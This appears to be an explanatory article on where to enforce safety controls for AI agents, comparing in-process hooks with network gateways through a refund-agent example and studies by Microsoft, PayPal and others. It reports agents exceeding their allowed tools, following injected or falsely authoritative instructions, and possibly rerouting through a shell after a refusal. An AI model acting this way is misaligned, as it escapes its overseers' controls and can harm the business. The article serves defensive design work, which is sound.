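# Where to enforce safety controls on AI agents: inside the agent's process or at a network gateway

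## How an agent acts, and where a check can stand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software, called the harness, carries them out. The model only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, such as querying a database, sending an email, editing a file or running a command. It then gives the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. Companies let agents work this way on customer accounts and internal systems, usually without a person approving each step.

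An agent can make a mistake, and an outsider can trick it, so companies add safety controls that check an action before it takes effect. Checking afterwards is often too late. Errico (2026) points out in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for such controls, that nobody can recall a sent email or a completed transfer, and that agents can act hundreds of times a minute, faster than any human reviewer can follow. Most engineers who build these controls accept this, but they disagree about whether the check should run inside the agent's process, at a gateway on the network, or in the operating system beneath the agent.

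A single example will serve for all three. An online shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools. The refund tool runs on a server elsewhere in the company's network and pays money back to a customer's card. The file tool runs on the same machine as the agent, where it reads and writes case notes and customer records. The last tool is a shell, through which the agent can run commands on that machine. The shop has three rules:

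- A refund over $500 needs a person's approval.
- Customer records must not leave the company.
- The agent may contact only hosts (machines on a network) that the company has approved.

The shop runs many copies of the agent at once and also limits their combined refunds to $10,000 a day.

### One refund, from the model to the tool and back

A customer writes that a $620 espresso machine arrived broken. The harness passes the message to the model with a list of tools the model may use. The harness has built part of that list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools on tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to an agent. Under *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that governs this exchange, the harness sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description,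 and a schema for its arguments.

The model then produces a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Here the tool is `issue_refund`, and the arguments are an order number and an amount of 620. No money has moved yet, because the call is still only text. The harness reads the call, finds the server that offers the tool, and sends that server a `tools/call` request with the same name and arguments. The refund server pays the customer and returns a result, with a flag that marks whether the tool failed. The harness adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model either writes to the customer or makes another call.

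Errors return along the same route. The specification recommends that harnesses pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. If a check reports a refusal as a tool error, the model may therefore try a different call to reach the same goal.

MCP messages mean the same thing on every channel, but the channels carry them in physically different ways, and much of the argument about where to place controls depends on that difference. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard channels. The refund tool uses Streamable HTTP, in which every message is an ordinary web request to the server's address. The file tool uses stdio, in which the harness starts the tool server as a child process on its own machine and exchanges lines of text with it over that process's standard input and output, without using a network.

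The shell in this example uses neither channel. The harness starts the command directly, and the command can then open files and connections without another tool call. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 routes that a model's decision can take to its effect. They assume that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed.

### The places along the way

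The first place to check the refund is a hook in the harness. Many harnesses run a function the developer chooses before each tool call. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, offers a hook named `on_tool_start`, and coding agents such as Claude Code have permission modes that do a similar job. A check here can read the tool's name, its arguments, and the conversation that led to the call.

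A developer can also put the check in a library that wraps either each tool's code or the client that sends MCP requests. The library runs in the same operating-system process as the harness and shares its memory. According to Errico, this method can cover database drivers, file access and shell commands as well as MCP calls, if the developer wraps each one.

Once the refund request leaves the process, a gateway can intercept it. A gateway is a proxy in a separate process that receives the agent's model or tool traffic, applies policy and forwards what it allows. A gateway deployed beside one agent, on the same machine or in the same pod (a group of containers that run together), is a sidecar. A shared gateway serves many agents. Baeke (2026), in *agentgateway*, describes a small shared installation in which two agents reach their models and tool servers only through one open-source proxy.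 The proxy checks each agent's key, applies limits, logs the request and adds the real credentials before it forwards the call, so the agents do not need to hold those credentials.

The current version of MCP, released in July 2026, makes this kind of interception easier. It requires every HTTP request to carry its method and tool name in headers, the labelled lines that precede the request's body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore refuse a call to `issue_refund` by reading the header alone. A tool's developer can also have chosen arguments copied into headers, but only if they are text, true-or-false values or whole numbers. For the $500 rule, this means a refund amount can be copied if it is in whole cents, but if the tool declares it as a decimal number of dollars, the gateway has to read the body. The body remains the authoritative copy in either case.

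The request then reaches the refund server, which can refuse it. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but only recommends that harnesses ask a person to confirm sensitive operations. A server can also, in effect, pause a call by replying that it needs more input. The harness then sends the call again with the answer attached. The refund server could use this to request approval for the $620. The approval would come through the harness, however, so a shop that wants proof of a human decision needs other evidence.

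The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits beneath all of this. It opens files, starts processes and makes connections for every program. A check can attach to these events, and on Linux it often does so through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. For the refund, the kernel receives a request to connect to a certain address and send some bytes. Those bytes are normally encrypted, so a check there can't read the tool's name or the amount.

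These places fall into three groups. An in-process control, whether a hook or a library, runs in the agent's process. A gateway, whether a sidecar or shared, runs in its own process and handles the traffic that reaches it. A kernel-level control runs in the operating system and acts on files, processes and connections.

The tool server is less central to the dispute because a company can add checks only to the tools it operates, which Errico counts as partial coverage. He treats vendor-hosted agents, such as ChatGPT, as a separate case. Their customers do not control the agent's code, network, or machine, and depend on the vendor to provide a hook.

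### Stopping an action and deciding about it

Each of these controls decides whether to allow an action and enforces that decision, and separate components can do these two jobs. The policy engine makes the decision from written rules. The enforcement point is where software stops the action or lets it through. Open Policy Agent and Cedar are general-purpose policy engines that a company can use instead of writing its own.

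When the call for the $620 refund arrives, the enforcement point holds it and sends the engine a description. In Errico's scheme, the description includes the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identities behind the request, the session history, and the time. The engine can allow the action, deny it, modify its parameters, require a person's approval, or defer it until more information is available. It requires approval for this refund, so the enforcement point keeps holding the call.

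The enforcement point and the engine can run in different places. A library inside the agent's process can include its own engine or query a remote one for each decision. When a vendor hosts the agent, the enforcement point is in the vendor's system, but the engine can be in the customer's. Errico recommends that a company running both kinds of agent use one engine for all the enforcement points.

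A library that queries a remote engine makes a network trip for every decision, so it loses some of the speed people expect of in-process checks, but it gains central rules, which people tend to attribute to gateways. "In-process" and "gateway" describe where the enforcement point is, so a claim about delay or central management may really be about the engine. Separating the engine from the enforcement point also adds a new way to fail. If the engine does not respond, the enforcement point must either refuse everything (fail closed) or let everything through (fail open).

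The shop's $500 rule needs only the name and amount of one call, but its daily limit needs a running total across every copy of the agent. For example, 21 refunds of $480 come to $10,080, though none of them requires approval. The enforcement points must therefore use a shared count, wherever they are.

The rule on customer records depends on what happened earlier in the session. In one of Errico's examples, an agent can legitimately query the customer database and can legitimately email a partner firm, but doing one and then the other sends customer data out of the company. The model may also summarise or rephrase the data in between, which makes it hard to trace. The rule on approved hosts covers connections, whether they come from a tool call or from a command the agent started from the shell. When a shell command opens the connection, there is no tool name to identify it.

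### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for judging checks of this kind since the early 1970s. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs on it. A panel studied the problem, and its report, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, identified the main danger as a hostile user who would modify the operating system "to by-pass or suspend security controls". The idea that came out of this work is the reference monitor, a check that stands between every program and everything the program tries to use. It has to meet three requirements:

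1. **Always invoked.** No action reaches its target without passing through the check.
2. **Tamperproof.** The programs that the check governs cannot alter it or switch it off.
3. **Small enough to verify.** People can analyse and test the whole of it, and so have good grounds for believing that it works.

The first two requirements depend on the third. In 1972 the usual way to test a system's security was to have a "tiger team" try to break into it. Anderson reported that every known team had succeeded. He added that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. Confidence has to come from examining the mechanism itself, which is practical only if the mechanism is small.

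Much like the Air Force's user, an agent with a shell can write and run programs on a machine that may also be running some of the checks on it. This matters even if the agent is not hostile, because an attacker can hide instructions in a document, an email or a tool's output, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. This attack is known as prompt injection. Errico therefore treats the model and the harness together as possibly compromised. He trusts the control itself, the store that holds its rules, and the operating system, network and hardware underneath.

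The old standard fits agents imperfectly. Anderson's panel held that security has little chance of success when it is added to an existing system, and a gateway or library is usually added to a harness that somebody else wrote. The Air Force's monitor also only had to check whether a user may read or write a file, whereas the rule on customer records requires a judgement about what a piece of text contains and where it came from. Software that can make such judgements is unlikely to be small, so an organization that wants to enforce more meaningful rules may have to accept a check that is harder to verify.

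Even so, the three requirements are a common basis for comparing the competing designs. The dispute is over which requirements each placement meets, and how much delay and engineering work it adds.

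## The case for checking inside the agent's process

In-process controls can check every tool call because each call passes through the harness before it goes anywhere else. The shop's three tools use different channels, but a check in the harness runs before a call reaches any of them. This partly meets the reference monitor's first requirement, that no action reach its target unchecked.

A check inside the agent's process can also use information the harness already has. The harness has decoded the arguments, so a rule can compare the refund amount with 500 without recovering it from network traffic. The harness also holds the session data that the rule on customer records depends on: the customer's messages, the results of earlier calls and the permissions the user has granted.

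Checking inside the process has the clearest advantage with local tools. The file tool uses no network, and many other tools are functions in the harness's code. A network gateway never receives calls to these tools unless a developer reroutes them. With the shell, an in-process check can read a command before it starts, but it can't track what the command does once it is running.

With checks inside the agent's process, the shop would also have no new service to deploy and no extra network connection that could fail in the middle of a refund. Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, sums up the appeal as "no sidecars, no proxies", and he puts the added delay at under a tenth of a millisecond. He is the Microsoft engineer who created the Agent Governance Toolkit, the best-known product built on this argument.

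*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built around an in-process check. It puts local functions, shell commands, MCP tools and sub-agents (agents that the first one starts) into a single registry, and sends every proposed call through one decision procedure. Based on the tool, its arguments, the session state and the current policy, the procedure allows the call, asks a person, or denies it. It applies fixed safety checks first, then any restrictions for the current task, then the general rules, so a broad permission can't override a prohibition set for the task. If no rule matches, the tool's own settings determine whether the harness asks a person or goes ahead.

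Other designs use the same idea. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, lets developers write rules that block unsafe actions before they run. In the Strands Agents framework, a hook can also "steer" the agent by returning guidance instead of a plain refusal, as Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents for Microsoft's rules.

The case for in-process checks assumes that the harness can be trusted. Jin and colleagues treat the model as unreliable but trust the host application and the enforcement code, and they claim no formal guarantee of safety. The case is much weaker if the harness may be compromised, as Errico assumes, because the check shares memory with the code it governs.

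### The refund rule in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft released its toolkit as open-source software in April 2026. The announcement, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes a policy engine that evaluates each action before it runs, and hooks that connect the engine to existing agent frameworks. The engine accepts rules in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, or in Rego and Cedar, two languages for writing policies.

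The clearest walkthrough is Microsoft blogger jordanselig's *Govern AI Agents on App Service with the Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026). The blogger added the toolkit to a travel-planning application with six agents and reports that this took about 30 minutes. The application reads a policy file when it starts and builds an engine from it. To place the toolkit's hook in the path of every tool call, the developer adds `UseGovernance` to the code that constructs each agent.

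The shop's refund would go through the same steps. The model outputs a call to `issue_refund` with an amount of 620. Before the harness runs the tool, the hook passes the details of the call to the engine, which looks for matching rules. If several match, the engine applies the one with the highest priority, so a temporary ban at priority 100 overrides a standing permission at priority 10. If none match, the engine applies the policy's default, which is to deny in jordanselig's file. The harness then either runs the tool or blocks the call and logs the reason.

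For YAML conditions, jordanselig lists equality checks, pattern matching and Boolean logic, but not numerical comparisons. The $500 limit therefore fits more naturally in Rego. Adapted from the walkthrough's own Rego example, the rule might look like this:

```
default allow_tool_call = false

allow_tool_call {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount <= 500
}
```

The first line refuses every call by default. The rest allows a refund of up to $500, as long as the hook passes the amount to the engine under that name. The engine would then allow a $480 refund but refuse the $620 refund.

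The shop wanted a person to approve the larger refund, but this rule refuses it. The toolkit can require approval. In an example from *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), any action whose name begins with `delete_` needs two approvals within 30 minutes. That example selects actions by name, not by amount, so the developer could create a separate tool for larger refunds, `issue_large_refund`, and require approval for every call to it. The $500 cap would stay on the ordinary tool. This does what the shop wants, but part of the policy now depends on how the developer has divided up the tools, and someone who reads only the rules could miss it.

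The $10,000 daily limit is harder to enforce. mosiddi describes the engine as stateless, meaning that each request carries its own context and the engine keeps nothing between requests, so a running total has to come from somewhere else. Siddique shows a separate component for limits of this kind. In his example, three agents report 40, 35 and 30 calls within a minute, and the component slows them down because the total of 105 exceeds the limit of 100. Those agents share one object in memory, but the shop's copies run separately and would need a shared store, which removes some of the simplicity of having no extra service. The example also counts calls that agents have already reported, whereas a limit on money has to include the proposed refund in the total before the payment goes out.

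Access to the session helps only if the rules use it, as the rule on customer records shows. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, a post from April 2026, acknowledges that the toolkit evaluates each call separately and does not yet detect when a series of permitted calls adds up to something forbidden. It would therefore miss Errico's combination of a database query and an email. By May, Siddique was describing a partial remedy, in which an agent declares its planned actions and the toolkit checks each later action against them. His sample code uses a setting called a soft block, which lets an undeclared action proceed but raises an alert and lowers the agent's trust score. The shop would need the stricter setting, which denies the action.

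### What the red-team figures compare

Microsoft's main evidence for the toolkit's approach is a red-team test, in which testers tried to make an agent break its rules. They used 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate requests. Microsoft reports that with safety instructions in the prompt as the only protection, the agent violated policy in 26.67% of the adversarial scenarios, which works out to 12 of the 45.

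The matching figure for enforcement, 0%, comes from the *Agent Control Plane* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Agent Control Plane is an earlier package by Siddique, so the 0% is strictly a result for that package, although the number of prompts and the baseline rate are the same as Microsoft's. The adversarial prompts were 15 direct requests for forbidden actions, 15 prompt injections and 15 attempts at social engineering. The package blocked all 45 and allowed all 15 legitimate requests.

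The 0% result mainly shows that the rules covered the actions in these prompts, since a rule that denies every destructive database command will do so however persuasive the request is. The project that built the engine also assembled the test. The PyPI page doesn't name the model behind the 26.67% baseline, and a model that follows instructions more reliably would presumably do better. The test included only 15 legitimate requests, and none were wrongly refused. If the true rate of wrongful refusals were 18%, that would still happen about one time in 20.

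More importantly for the choice of placement, the test compares rules written in a prompt with rules enforced in code, and it doesn't vary where that code runs. A gateway with the same rules should refuse the same calls, as long as it receives them. The result is a good reason to enforce rules in code, but it doesn't favor either location.

### Gates that read the database

A more careful study, *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), shows what checks with access to arguments and state can achieve and how they go wrong. It uses the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers by calling tools that change a database. The benchmark scores each task by the database's final state. The airline's rules are in a document that the model has to follow, and the tools do not enforce them. For example, if the model calls the cancellation tool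 on a non-refundable booking, the tool will cancel it.

The resulting mistakes are hard to notice. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, no tool reported an error, but the database ended up wrong. An operator reading the transcript would have seen a polite conversation and a task that appeared complete.

They added what they call gates, short functions that run before a tool changes anything. Each gate has the form

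g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

and involves no further call to a model. If a gate rejects the call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The main experiment used four gates. One blocked cancellations that the fare rules forbid, one checked changes to baggage, one stopped changes to the number of passengers, and one refused changes to any record that the agent had not yet read in that session.

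With gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts at each. A repeat with 15 fresh attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved more, with the share of tasks completed in all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, as one would expect if the gates caused it.

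The gates helped most clearly on a task in which the customer lies to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one without them. A better prompt would not help much here, because the model has the rule but is working from false facts. The gate checked the booking record instead of relying on the customer's story. The shop could use a similar gate to compare a refund request with the actual order.

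The quality of the gates varied a great deal. Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution makes the same change that the gate blocked. They tested five candidates in this way, including one on basic-economy fares that they left out of the main experiment:

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
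| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic-economy fares | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. A deterministic check repeats its mistakes as consistently as its correct decisions. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the agent's success rate, so one good rule accounts for nearly all of the gain. Even after a correct rejection, the agent did not always complete the task. In one case the same gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and it failed all five attempts.

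The benefit of gates also depends on how much the tools already enforce. In the benchmark's retail part, the tools already refuse many forbidden changes, and adding gates made no clear difference on eight tasks (62.5% success without them and 57.8% with them). A coding error in one gate blocked retries that the tool would have accepted. If the shop runs its own refund server, it may do better to put the $500 rule there.

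Better models may need such gates less often, but the stronger model in the study, gpt-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. Newer models have since overtaken gpt-5.2. Reddy and colleagues call the improvement only suggestive, because they did not repeat the test and the low end of the margin of error is close to zero. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them, and did not try repeating the relevant rules more forcefully in the prompt.

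The study's gates ran inside the benchmark's own program, with direct access to the database and to the record of what the agent had read, so they could be written as a few lines of Python. A gateway could apply the same rules, but someone would have to connect it to the database and give it a way to follow each session. In-process checks are more convenient in this respect, but this study doesn't compare placements either, so it doesn't measure how much more convenient they are.

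### An agent that only looks governed

An in-process check works only if a developer sets it up correctly, and a developer using the toolkit can easily get this wrong without noticing. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the engine allows every action if it has no policies loaded. A developer can install the toolkit, connect it to the agent and forget to load the policy file. The dashboard then shows the agent as "governed" even though no rule applies to it. Microsoft credits an outside red-team analysis by Periculo with finding this risk.

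This can happen in Microsoft's own sample code. In jordanselig's application, if an error occurs while loading the policy, the code prints a console message ending with "Running without governance" and starts the agents anyway. If the policy file is missing, the agents start with no message at all. The policy's deny-by-default setting doesn't help in either case because it is in the file that wasn't loaded. At launch, Microsoft said it had built governance into the execution path because people tend not to adopt optional security, but the agents in this sample can run without it.

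The toolkit has safeguards against this. In strict mode, it denies any action that no rule explicitly allows. If the engine fails while evaluating a call, the toolkit denies the call. Developers can run two commands, `agt audit` and `agt doctor`, to confirm that the policies have loaded and the components have started properly. Microsoft says it is still building a startup warning for missing policies and a dashboard that shows whether enforcement is active.

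These measures could catch the forgotten file, but a developer has to choose strict mode and remember to run the commands, and a warning does not stop an agent from starting. The shop could also make its application refuse to start unless the engine rejects a test refund of $501. This check takes only a few lines of code, but developers would have to add it to every agent application in the company, and a new agent without the hook would never run it.

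No startup check can verify that the rules are right. Strict mode will enforce a careless rule that allows refunds of any size, and `agt audit` will find a policy in place. mosiddi warns that companies must review and adapt the toolkit's sample rules before using them in production. In its assessment, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the consultancy Rubinlake expects most teams to have more trouble with deciding who owns the policy files than with the enforcement engine.

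### The same engine in another process

Because the toolkit's engine is stateless, a company can also run it outside the agent's process, as a sidecar, a serverless function, or a shared service behind a load balancer. mosiddi gives the example of running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one container and the toolkit in a second container beside it. The two communicate over the machine's internal network connection. The shop could move its Rego rule from a library to a sidecar without rewriting it, so a company that chooses this toolkit still has to decide where to enforce its rules.

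If the harness only queries the sidecar about each refund, enforcement still happens in the harness, and a harness that skips the query can pay the $620 anyway. The sidecar becomes a gateway only if the refund request must pass through it to reach the refund server.

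## The case for checking at a network gateway

If the refund server accepts only requests that carry the gateway's credential, the harness has to use the gateway to issue refunds. The server will reject a $620 request that the harness sends directly. This also means that if a developer forgets to connect an agent to the gateway, the agent can't issue any refunds, whereas forgetting to add an in-process hook lets the agent issue them unchecked.

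The agent also has no access to the gateway's rules. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway for tool calls that keeps its policy on a separate host, for which the agent has no credentials. An attacker who takes over the harness can send any request but can't read or raise the $500 limit. A check inside the harness lacks this protection. Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) argues that once an attacker compromises the agent's runtime, every control inside it fails too. Traefik sells a gateway, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

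Traefik's main example is a March 2026 attack in which a compromised version of the Python package LiteLLM stole passwords and keys. But LiteLLM is itself a gateway, one of the seven that *GatewayBench* (2026) compares. Moving a check into another process protects it from the agent but not from bad code in the gateway.

A shared gateway also lets a company change a rule once for every agent. If fraud rises and the shop wants to lower its approval limit to $200, it edits one policy instead of every agent. InfoQ's *An Evolutionary Architecture Pattern for Managing AI's Pace of Change* calls this essential for filters against prompt injection, because attackers' methods change faster than a company can update many separate applications. A gateway makes it easier to revoke employees' access too. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, report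 that before their company had a gateway, cutting off a departing employee meant contacting every team that ran a tool server.

A shared gateway is also a convenient place to keep the running total for the $10,000 daily limit, although a busy gateway runs as several copies that must share that total.

### Model traffic and tool traffic

An agent sends requests to a model and to tools, and many companies put a different gateway on each route. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's Cosmos LLM Gateway, which controls what models a program may call. A companion system, the MCP Hub, controls what tools the program may reach.

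A model gateway receives the conversation, the list of tools and the model's answer. It can limit who uses which model and how much they spend, and check whether a prompt contains data that an outside company should not receive. That check matters for the shop's rule on customer records because, if a vendor runs the shop's model, every record the harness puts into a prompt leaves the company. For uses that need it, PayPal's gateway can block such a prompt, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the answer. It finds sensitive data with pattern rules and a detection model that PayPal hosts itself. Sasidharan and colleagues warn that the detector's accuracy varies with the type of data, so it reduces exposure but does not eliminate it.

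A tool gateway receives the name and arguments of each call, so it can apply the $500 rule. Gateways differ in what they check. Kumar and colleagues' gateway decides whether a person or agent may access a tool, while the system behind the tool decides which records they may touch. Alibaba Cloud's gateway, described in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), also controls access by identity, then logs in to the tools on the agent's behalf. Kodathala's gateway also checks arguments, including file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of writes.

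### A request through PayPal's gateway

PayPal's model gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day, across more than 100 models. PayPal built it on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy. When a developer's coding agent asks a model for its next step, the request goes through these stages:

1. The agent sends the request with an access token that PayPal issued to the developer. Envoy holds the request and passes it to a separate program, the control service.
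2. The control service authenticates the developer, reads the model's name from the body of the request and looks it up in a registry of approved models.
3. It checks whether this developer may use this model. If not, the gateway replies that it can't find the model, exactly as it would for a model that doesn't exist, so nobody can use refusals to discover hidden models.
4. It obtains the credential for the model's vendor, then checks the developer's budget and rate limits. If the request passes, the control service rewrites it for the vendor's address.
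5. A filter inside Envoy translates the request into the vendor's format, and Envoy sends it.
6. The answer streams back in small chunks. The filter translates each one and counts the tokens. At the end, the control service works out the price and adds it to the developer's recorded spending.

For policy decisions, the control service gathers facts such as the developer's place in the company and spending so far, sends them to Open Policy Agent, and enforces the result.

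Sasidharan and colleagues divide the work between the control service and the filter by whether a task depends on other systems. Identity checks, reporting lines, spending totals and secrets do, so the control service handles them in its own process, and PayPal can add copies of it without adding proxies. Translation needs no other system, but it has to process every chunk of an answer, and there can be thousands. Sending each chunk over the network would add too much delay, so the translation code runs inside Envoy as a WebAssembly module, a small sandboxed program.

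The choice between a library and a separate service therefore comes up again inside the gateway. Here it depends mainly on delay. Trust matters much less, because PayPal operates both parts and the agent cannot alter either.

By default, no answer waits for the control service. The filter reports which tools the model called, but only after the answer's last chunk, when the harness may already have the call. A gateway like this would detect the $620 refund too late to stop it, so the shop would still need a check at the tool gateway.

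PayPal also counts a request against a developer's budget only after the answer arrives and the cost is known, so a developer just below the limit can end up slightly above it. The shop can avoid this because it knows a refund's amount beforehand.

### Credentials the agent never holds

In credential brokering, a gateway keeps the real credentials and attaches them to approved requests. In Kumar and colleagues' system, a user logs in through the company's usual sign-on page. The gateway stores the resulting access token and gives the agent's software a session handle, a reference that means nothing outside the gateway. Each later call carries the handle, and the gateway finds the matching token, renews it if necessary and forwards the call. For an agent that runs without a user, someone stores the tool's key in the gateway in advance. Kodathala's agents refer to a secret by name, and the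 gateway fills in the value only after approving the call.

An attacker who breaks into the shop's agent would then find the session handle but no key to the refund server. Until someone cancels the handle, the attacker could use it for anything the agent is allowed to do, including issuing $480 refunds up to the daily limit. Brokering limits the attacker to what the policy permits, so the protection it provides depends on how good the policy is.

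A gateway can also introduce a new flaw. Suppose the refund server accepts only one shared account, and the gateway attaches that account's credential to every request. Anyone who can reach the refund tool then has all the account's powers. Security engineers call such a gateway a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Kumar and colleagues' gateway checks that the user may act through the shared account before attaching the credential, and it logs both identities.

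Credential brokering can't control tools that don't need a credential. When Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on, the model used those tools without contacting the gateway.

### Hiding tools and checking calls

A tool gateway can also hide tools from the model. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built an MCP proxy that does this. Each tool has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent carries a signed token containing its role. When the harness requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those whose tags match the role. PayPal's public MCP server has a similar feature in production. Tavakoli (2025), in *Expanding PayPal’s Remote MCP Server Tools*, reports that the server shows users and models only the tools their token permits.

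A model can still call a hidden tool, because it might invent the tool's name or find it in a malicious document. The proxy therefore checks the agent's role again when a call arrives, and this second check enforces the rule.

Uppala compared the proxy with written instructions on 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool outside its role. Some named the forbidden action and others only implied it. Some claimed special authority, and the rest began with a harmless request that led up to a forbidden one. The models chose from between 71 and 182 tools, under three conditions. In the first, they received all the tools and no guidance. In the second, the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade the others. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

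| Model | No guidance | List in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, a message to an analytics agent claimed to come from the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund. Without guidance, the model chose the refund tool. Across such tasks, it chose a forbidden tool in 96% without guidance and in 22% with the list in the prompt.

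The zeros follow from the design, since the models could choose only from the list they received. The other figures probably overstate the danger, because Uppala made the models choose a tool every time, so they could not refuse. In a separate test, Uppala let the models call nothing and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not fulfil. With only the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases. Qwen made none in 35%, which rose to 86% when the proxy hid the forbidden tools, so hiding them helped the weaker model far more.

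Shorter tool lists did not always help the models complete legitimate requests. On 140 such requests, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the prompt to 82.1% with the proxy, but Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy refused no permitted calls, so the drop came from how Qwen chose among the remaining tools.

For the shop, the main limitation of Uppala's proxy is that it checks only a tool's category. An agent with the "payments" tag can call the refund tool for any amount, so the $500 rule needs a gateway that also checks the call's arguments. Kodathala tested one on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients and blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% for both models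 tested.

Like Microsoft's red-team test, these experiments don't show that a gateway is safer than an in-process check with the same rules. A harness can shorten the list of tools it gives the model, and Kodathala acknowledges that any policy layer with the same list of recipients would have blocked the same payments. He did not compare his gateway with an in-process defence. The claim that a separate process is safer therefore rests on reasoning about what a compromised agent can reach.

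### When the gateway fails

The most common objection is that a gateway is a single point of failure. *The AI Gateway Is the SPOF Nobody Named* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes how a thin layer for switching between vendors can grow until it holds the keys to six vendors and every AI feature in a company depends on it. If that gateway breaks, it can stop every agent at once, whereas the failure of an in-process check with its own engine affects only one agent.

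PayPal's answer is to decide in advance what each failure will do:

| What fails | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The control service is down | Rejects the request |
| It can't evaluate an access rule | Refuses access |
| It can't evaluate a spending rule | Refuses, or only logs the error if the rule is on trial |
| A data-protection check can't finish | Does not send the request |
| The configuration is invalid at startup | Does not start |
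| A new version of the policy won't load | Keeps the last version that worked |
| The metrics service is down | Lets traffic continue |

Access control and data protection fail closed because a rule that stops working in an outage gives no protection when something has already gone wrong. If they failed open, an attacker could switch off the gateway's rules by overloading it. Monitoring fails open because losing some measurements does less harm than stopping everyone's work. The startup rule is the opposite of the one in Microsoft's sample application, which starts its agents even when it can't load a policy.

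Keeping the last good policy prevents a faulty update from stopping traffic, but it can also delay an urgent change. If the shop lowers its limit to $200 and the new policy fails to load, the gateway keeps allowing refunds of $500. PayPal's system shows administrators both the version they saved and the version in force, so they can at least notice when the two differ.

A bad rule in a central policy also affects every agent at once, so PayPal first runs new rules in shadow mode. The gateway evaluates them on real traffic and records what they would have done, but blocks nothing.

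PayPal reports 99.999% availability for the gateway, or about five minutes of downtime a year if the figure refers to time. It measures this with its own indicator, "availability to business", and presents it as a past result, not a commitment. Rules for handling failures weren't enough to reach that level, so PayPal also runs the gateway in several regions and starts new copies before stopping old ones. A smaller company might manage 99.9%, or almost nine hours of downtime a year.

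If the shop's tool gateway fails closed, the agent can't issue refunds for those nine hours, not even $20 refunds that break no rule. It can still talk to customers, but staff have to issue payments by hand or ask people to wait. The model may also respond to the errors by trying another route, such as the shell. If the model gateway goes down, the agent can't work at all. For refunds, the delay is probably worth accepting, since the shop can pay a customer late but may never recover money it sent to a thief. A hospital or an emergency service might have to choose differently.

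Careful rules about failure don't help if an attacker takes control of the gateway. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway can reach every vendor, which makes it a valuable target. Kodathala says that a compromised gateway defeats his design.

### What a request does not reveal

A gateway also has less information than the harness about why the agent made a request. In InfoQ's example, an agent refunds the wrong customer, but the request has the right format and a valid credential, so nothing in it looks wrong. Content is hard to judge too. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that permissions for individual calls can't catch sensitive text sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. In Errico's example of the email to a partner firm, a gateway that checks only the recipient would let the customer data through.

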